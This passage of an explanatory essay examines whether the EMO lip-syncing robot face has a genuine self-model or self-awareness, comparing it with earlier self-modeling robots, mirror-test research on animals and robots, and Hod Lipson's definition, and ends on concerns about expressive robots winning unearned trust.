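For the damage test, the team replaced a straight link with a bent one. The predicted images no longer matched the real ones, and further training on pictures of the bent arm restored the match. The team tried this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new pictures. They report the recovery as image error and don't describe the arm repeating the spiral with its bent link.

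The story about EMO and the mirror also has a precedent in this project. The paper describes a camera on a metal frame, one meter from the arm, and mentions mirrors only as a comparison with how people learn about their bodies. But the photo caption in Columbia Engineering's announcement, which came before the one for EMO, describes the robot as observing "its reflection in a mirror", as if the comparison were part of the experiment.

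### How much data a repair needs

The oldest robot needed the least new data after damage. It made 16 movements, compared with 50 scans for the 2022 arm and as many as 10,000 pictures in the bent-link test. The 2006 software needed less because it had only a handful of limb sizes to correct, while the later networks had to relearn part of a detailed body shape. A model with few adjustable parts is quick to repair, but only if it can represent the damage.

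*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modeling with a rival approach, control adaptation, in which a robot searches directly for movements that still work without modeling what happened to its body. Control adaptation often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the intact one. Self-modeling can handle much larger changes, but the paper calls it "sample intensive". A robot with a slightly worn joint may not need a full new self-model.

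EMO's lips would probably develop small, gradual faults, such as stretched silicone or a loosened linkage. The five earlier robots faced sudden, obvious damage, such as a missing leg part or a dead motor. Their tests therefore provide little evidence of how soon a self-model would reveal a lip closing half a millimeter short.

### Five bodies and a face

| Robot | What the model represents | Direction | Reusable for new tasks? | Tested after damage? |
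|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Layout and size of the limbs | Forward | Yes, but tested only on walking | Yes, it walked with a new gait |
| Arm, 2019 | Where the arm ends up | Forward | Yes, for moving objects and writing | Yes, it picked up objects again |
| Arm, 2022 | The space the body fills | Forward | Yes, for three planning tasks | Yes, but only the model's accuracy |
| Legged robot with 12 motors, 2025 | Motion that follows an action | Forward | Yes, for different ways of moving | Yes, with a broken leg |
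| Arms filmed by one camera, 2025 | The space the body fills | Forward | Yes, for a spiral and obstacles | Yes, but only the model's accuracy |
| EMO's lips, 2026 | Commands for a wanted lip image | Inverse | Only for new speech and songs | No |

"Forward" describes what each network or simulation predicts. All five robots still had to search for suitable commands using the model, a step that EMO's network makes unnecessary.

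### Has EMO's network earned the name?

Like most of the other robots, EMO started with motor babbling, without human labels or an engineer's formula. The lab had also used the word "self-model" loosely before. In 2021 Chen and colleagues listed "the mirror image of animatronic faces" among the things self-models had already covered, citing their work on Eva, whose motor commands came from an inverse model.

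There is a good practical reason for EMO to work backward. Chen's arm needed about three seconds of searching to find one pose. At 30 frames a second, EMO needs a new command every 33 milliseconds, so a search that slow would take almost five minutes for a sentence of 100 frames. The computer could do this in advance for a prepared speech but not during a conversation. (Newer hardware and a better starting guess would shorten the search, perhaps by a lot.)

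EMO's network is also reusable to some extent, since the team didn't have to retrain it for Arabic or for a song. It can do more than one fixed routine, but the task is always to match a target video of the lips.

The lab's own definition is the strongest evidence against calling EMO's inverse network a self-model. Chen and colleagues write that self-models let robots "consider outcomes of multiple possible future actions, without trying them out", which the inverse network can't do.

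The difference would matter if EMO's jaw motor started to overheat. With a forward model, a program could search for commands that produce nearly the same mouth shapes with less jaw movement, perhaps by raising the lower lip further. The team wouldn't have to retrain the model, because only the goal would have changed. EMO's inverse network gives one set of commands for each target and recent history, and it can't take the new goal into account, so the team would have to retrain it with a different penalty.

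Each of the earlier robots could also detect damage by comparing predictions with measurements, which EMO's network can't do by itself.

The earlier results also apply less well to EMO because its skin is soft. Hu, Lin and Lipson tested only rigid arms. They left compliant robots, whose shape changes under load, for future work and suggested measuring joint torque or motor current to handle them. EMO's silicone lips are compliant, and the 2026 system uses neither measurement. The four cited projects therefore support the general idea of learning a body from its own movements, but they are weak evidence that it works for a face.

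So EMO has a self-model in a narrow sense, a learned link between its motors and its appearance that is specific to its body. The lab's term for the 2024 head, "inverse self-model", is more accurate because it doesn't suggest that the robot can predict or plan as the earlier robots could. Closing that gap might not take much work, because the 20,000 babbling frames already pair commands with pictures. The team could train a second network on the same frames to predict the picture from the command.

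## Whether a robot that learns from its reflection is self-aware

Using images of your own body as data, recognizing that an image shows you, and being aware of yourself are different things. It is easy to confuse having a "self-model" with being "self-aware", especially when a university announcement describes a robot making faces at a mirror, but the distinction hardly depends on whether the mirror was real.

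Japanese macaques can use their own reflection without recognizing themselves in it. In *Mirror Self-Recognition and Self-Identification* (2018), the philosopher Alexandria Boyle describes macaques that learned to press lit keys in the right order while seeing their reaching hand only in a mirror. The same monkeys kept failing tests of self-recognition. Self-awareness also doesn't require recognizing a reflection, since people blind from birth are self-aware without ever having seen one.

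### A red mark on a chimpanzee

The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the best-known test of self-recognition in 1970. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, describes how he put a full-length mirror outside the cages of chimpanzees for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee. After a few days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anesthetized them and put an odorless red dye on one brow and the top of the opposite ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he put the mirror back. Then they looked at their reflections and touched the marks, and some smelled their fingers afterward. Three species of macaque never did this, even after three weeks with a mirror.

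Gallup called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", as quoted in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*. He reasons that an animal can't work out who is in the mirror unless it already has a sense of self. He also thinks a self-aware animal can use its own experience to infer what others are thinking.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputed both the data and the conclusion. The phase without a mirror always came first, so the chimpanzees may have touched their faces more as the anesthetic wore off. The effect was also often small, according to Heyes (1995) in *Self-recognition in primates*. In one study, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and the differences between animals were much larger than the difference between those averages. In a later experiment reported by Gallup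 and colleagues, chimpanzees in front of the mirror touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively. This goes against the anesthetic explanation, because an animal that was merely waking up would also touch the unmarked side.

Heyes also argues that, even if every chimpanzee passed the mark test, an animal that uses a mirror to get information about its body doesn't necessarily have a concept of itself. It might see a marked chimpanzee, wonder whether it has a mark too, and check.

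Boyle takes a position between the two, arguing that recognizing yourself requires a thought like "that's me" but no thoughts about your own mind. The thought "that's me" treats you as one object among others in the world, so it can be mistaken. This seems right, and it suggests asking whether a robot ever has to decide if an image shows its own body, and whether it could get the answer wrong.

### The question EMO never faced

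EMO's system never had to identify the face in the pictures as its own, because Hu and colleagues had decided in advance that every picture from the babbling showed EMO carrying out its own commands.

If someone had pointed the camera at a second EMO head making its own random faces, the computer would have stored those pictures with the first head's commands and trained on them as usual. The finished network would have moved the lips badly, but nothing in the system would have identified the reason.

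EMO couldn't take Gallup's mark test as it stands, because it has no arms, but that would be a poor reason to fail the robot. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal calls it absurd to conclude that only species with hands, trunks or flexible necks can have a self-concept. A fairer version would require only that the system detect the mark. EMO would fail that too while speaking, since its network receives no camera image of its real face.

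### Robots that had to find themselves

Nico, a robot at Yale with the proportions of a one-year-old child, did have to decide whether what it saw was itself. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) let it watch its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. The arm moved to a new random position about every five seconds. From this the program learned that the arm visibly moved in about 73 percent of observations when the motors were running and in 11 percent when they were not. Inanimate objects seemed to move in about 2 percent of observations.

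These numbers are enough to sort new objects. Suppose the camera makes four observations, and Nico's motors run only during the first two. The table gives the probability of each pattern of movement under two explanations:

| Movement seen | The object is Nico | The object is inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, moving, still, still | 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.42 | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0004 |
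| Still, still, moving, moving | 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0009 | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Still throughout | 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.06 | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.92 |

The program also tests a third explanation, that the object is another person. It uses a copy of Nico's own model for this, but it has no record of when the other person's muscles are working, so it averages over all the possibilities. Some of them fit the second row well, so the program chooses "another person" there. In the first row, an exact match with Nico's own motors scores higher than the average, so the program chooses "Nico".

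Gold and Scassellati repeated the experiment 20 times. Each time, the program classified the mirror image as Nico after a single arm movement. It classified Gold as another person, whether he was checking his watch or juggling.

Nico's program could have given the wrong answer, so it solved a problem that Hu's team had solved by hand for EMO. But Gold and Scassellati suggest that the mirror test may not be about self-awareness at all, and they don't conclude that Nico is self-aware. Scassellati calls Nico's method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*.

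A robot can't identify its own reflection just by checking when something moves if several robots move at once. *BrainCog* (2022) describes three identical robots that waved their arms in front of a mirror at the same time. Each had first learned how the angle of its arm related to the angle in the camera image. It then predicted what its own movement should look like and picked the reflection that matched most closely.

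Mirrors also complicate geometry, because an object's reflection appears to be behind the glass. In 2012 Hart and Scassellati, in *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, had the robot Nico look at its hand in a mirror in several poses and calculate the viewpoint from which the reflection appeared to be taken. The program could then use the mirror like an extra camera. Its average error in locating the hand was about 32 millimeters using the mirror, compared with 5 millimeters when looking at the hand directly. EMO's system doesn't need this calculation, because it compares pictures with other pictures and doesn't have to locate anything in space.

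*Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012) reports that the Yale team expected Nico to pass the mirror test within a couple of months. According to the Yale Daily News, Hart planned to let Nico learn the shape and coloring of its body, then change something and have the robot find the difference in a mirror. Ambarish Goswami of the Honda Research Institute told the newspaper that this would be "purely an image-processing program."

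Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, built something similar for Nao, a small humanoid robot. They trained a network on 800 mirror images to predict how Nao's face should look when its head was at a given angle. Then they stuck a colored note on the face and compared the prediction with the reflection. Eyes and shiny spots are hard to predict even on an unmarked face, so the program scored each pixel by how unusual its error was:

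$$S = \frac{\lvert I - \hat{I} \rvert - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *I* is the pixel's brightness, $\hat{I}$ is the prediction, μ is the usual error at that pixel, and σ² is the variance of that error. Suppose the error is 0.2 on both an eye and the forehead. If the eye's usual error is 0.1 with a variance of 0.01, its score is 10. If the forehead's is 0.02 with a variance of 0.001, its score is 180, so the program looks for the mark there. Without the variance, many parts of the face stood out, and the program couldn't tell the mark from them.

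Nao then reached for the note, using a second network that converted the note's position in the picture into joint angles. The researchers had trained this network by moving the arm to various marks by hand. They also assumed that the robot could identify itself in the mirror. They acknowledge that they engineered these steps, and Gallup would not count the result as a pass. When other researchers trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies, Gallup and colleagues compared the training to teaching people the answers to an IQ test.

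EMO already has most of what it would need to find a mark on its face. Hoffmann and colleagues tried two networks for this, and the one that was an autoencoder did about as well as the other. EMO's VAE was trained only on unmarked faces, so it would probably rebuild a marked face without the mark, and subtracting one picture from the other would show where the mark was. If a small addition to the software could let EMO detect a mark, detecting one is weak evidence of self-awareness in a robot.

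### Lipson's definition

Hod Lipson says in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019) that "a system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware," a standard that doesn't rely on mirror tests. The degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. On this view, where your hand will move and why you exist are the same kind of question on different time scales. The lab's robots that modeled their own bodies are the evidence that a machine can begin to simulate itself.

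The easiest part to accept is that self-awareness comes in degrees. De Waal agrees, and argues that every animal needs some concept of itself. A monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will carry its weight before it jumps. But his argument is about evolution, in which complex abilities develop in small steps from simpler ones that related species share, so it doesn't show that a robot is anywhere on the same scale. Even if self-awareness comes in degrees, a robot could have none, just as some people read better than others but someone who can't tell one letter from another can't read at all.

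Lipson's claim that self-simulation is the root of self-awareness is a conjecture. In 2019 he suggested that the advantage of imagining oneself may have been the evolutionary origin of human self-awareness, as Evarts reports. A robot arm can show that a self-model is useful, but not what happened in human evolution. Monkeys are a problem for this idea because they must have excellent models of their bodies to move as they do, yet they don't recognize their reflections. Lipson could reply that self-simulation is only the beginning of self-awareness, and that monkeys have some self-awareness but lack whatever else self-recognition needs.

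The most serious objection is to the idea that a better simulation means more self-awareness. Controllers use body models to move robots accurately, and engineers have been giving robots such models for decades. Lipson uses the hand-coded model as the benchmark for a learned one. If a learned model makes an arm slightly self-aware, an equally accurate hand-coded model should too, and many ordinary factory robots would then be slightly self-aware.

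The 2019 arm's model was off by about four centimeters, which sounded "pretty lousy" to the journalist who interviewed Lipson. Lipson asked how close a person would get when reaching for something with their eyes closed. The journalist tried it with the edge of a laptop and missed by about the same distance, according to Curious For Living's *Machines like me* (2019). The comparison is a good defense of the arm's accuracy, but it exposes a problem for the definition of self-awareness, because a well-calibrated factory arm would miss by far less than the journalist did and nobody would call it more self-aware. Requiring a machine to predict itself further ahead doesn't solve the problem, since a phone that estimates how many hours its battery will last is also predicting its own future.

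Lipson could accept all this and say that the factory arm and the phone are self-aware to a tiny degree. He comes close when he tells Quanta Magazine, "You can argue that our definition is not really self-awareness." He says the definition's advantage is that it is concrete and measurable. This position is consistent, but under it, calling a robot "self-aware" means much less than most people would think.

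A better reply is to require that, besides making predictions, the robot learn its model, use it for many tasks and correct it when its body changes. The 2019 arm did these things. After it was damaged, its hand ended up 16 centimeters from where the model predicted, instead of within four. This mismatch revealed the damage, and relearning the model took only a tenth of the original babbling. The phone's battery estimate fails this test because it serves one purpose, and a factory arm fails if its model is fixed.

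The stricter test picks out more adaptable machines, but it shows awareness only if enough adaptability amounts to awareness. Functionalists think it could, because they define mental states by what those states do. The San Juan Daily Star places Lipson in this tradition and gives his criterion for consciousness as the ability to imagine yourself in the future. People who think experience is more than a set of abilities will reject that criterion, and no test of a robot arm can settle the disagreement. Lipson calls it "a leap of faith" to believe that this work will eventually lead to human-level cognition.

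EMO doesn't do well even by Lipson's definition, because its inverse model can't predict how the face will look and so doesn't simulate EMO. Hu and colleagues don't claim the robot is self-aware, and nothing in their experiments suggests that it is.

### What EMO sings and says

The Creative Machines Lab describes EMO's album as AI-generated. The song in the team's video came from Suno, a service that generates music, and EMO's networks only moved the lips to it. The lab's page for the album could still give the impression that EMO is self-aware, because it says EMO sings about its experiences as a new robot, and one song includes the lines "I wanna feel emotionally" and "I wanna be aware of it".

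EMO also mouthed the opposite claim, in one of the passages ChatGPT wrote for the lip tests: "Emotions and consciousness are not within my current capabilities." Its lip network receives mouth shapes, not words, so neither the song nor the denial is evidence about the robot.

### Trust that a face hasn't earned

People may still respond to a convincing face as if there were someone behind it. Hu and colleagues warn that others could exploit a robot's emotional appeal to win the trust of unsuspecting users, especially children, the elderly and people with cognitive decline. They also worry that even well-meant robots could create attachments that damage normal relationships. These warnings are uncomfortable because the same paper suggests using such robots in education and in elder care to slow cognitive decline.

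*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an expressive robot doesn't automatically win trust. In the experiment, 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of them and stayed still with others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions.

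The robot's mistakes reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether or not it was expressive. When the expressive robot made mistakes, people's oxytocin rose. This hormone is best known for its role in bonding, but the people with more of it trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpret the higher oxytocin as a sign of suspicion.

This is mildly reassuring, but Pepper's mistakes were easy to notice. Hu and colleagues worry that people will trust a robot more than they should, which is most dangerous when they can't tell that anything is wrong. Pepper was also expressive through gestures, nods and eye contact, not soft lips that follow speech. A more direct test would have EMO give the same plausible but wrong advice to two groups, using its learned lip movements with one and a jaw that follows the loudness of the voice with the other. If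 more people in the first group took the advice, the lip movements would be making people trust it without good reason.
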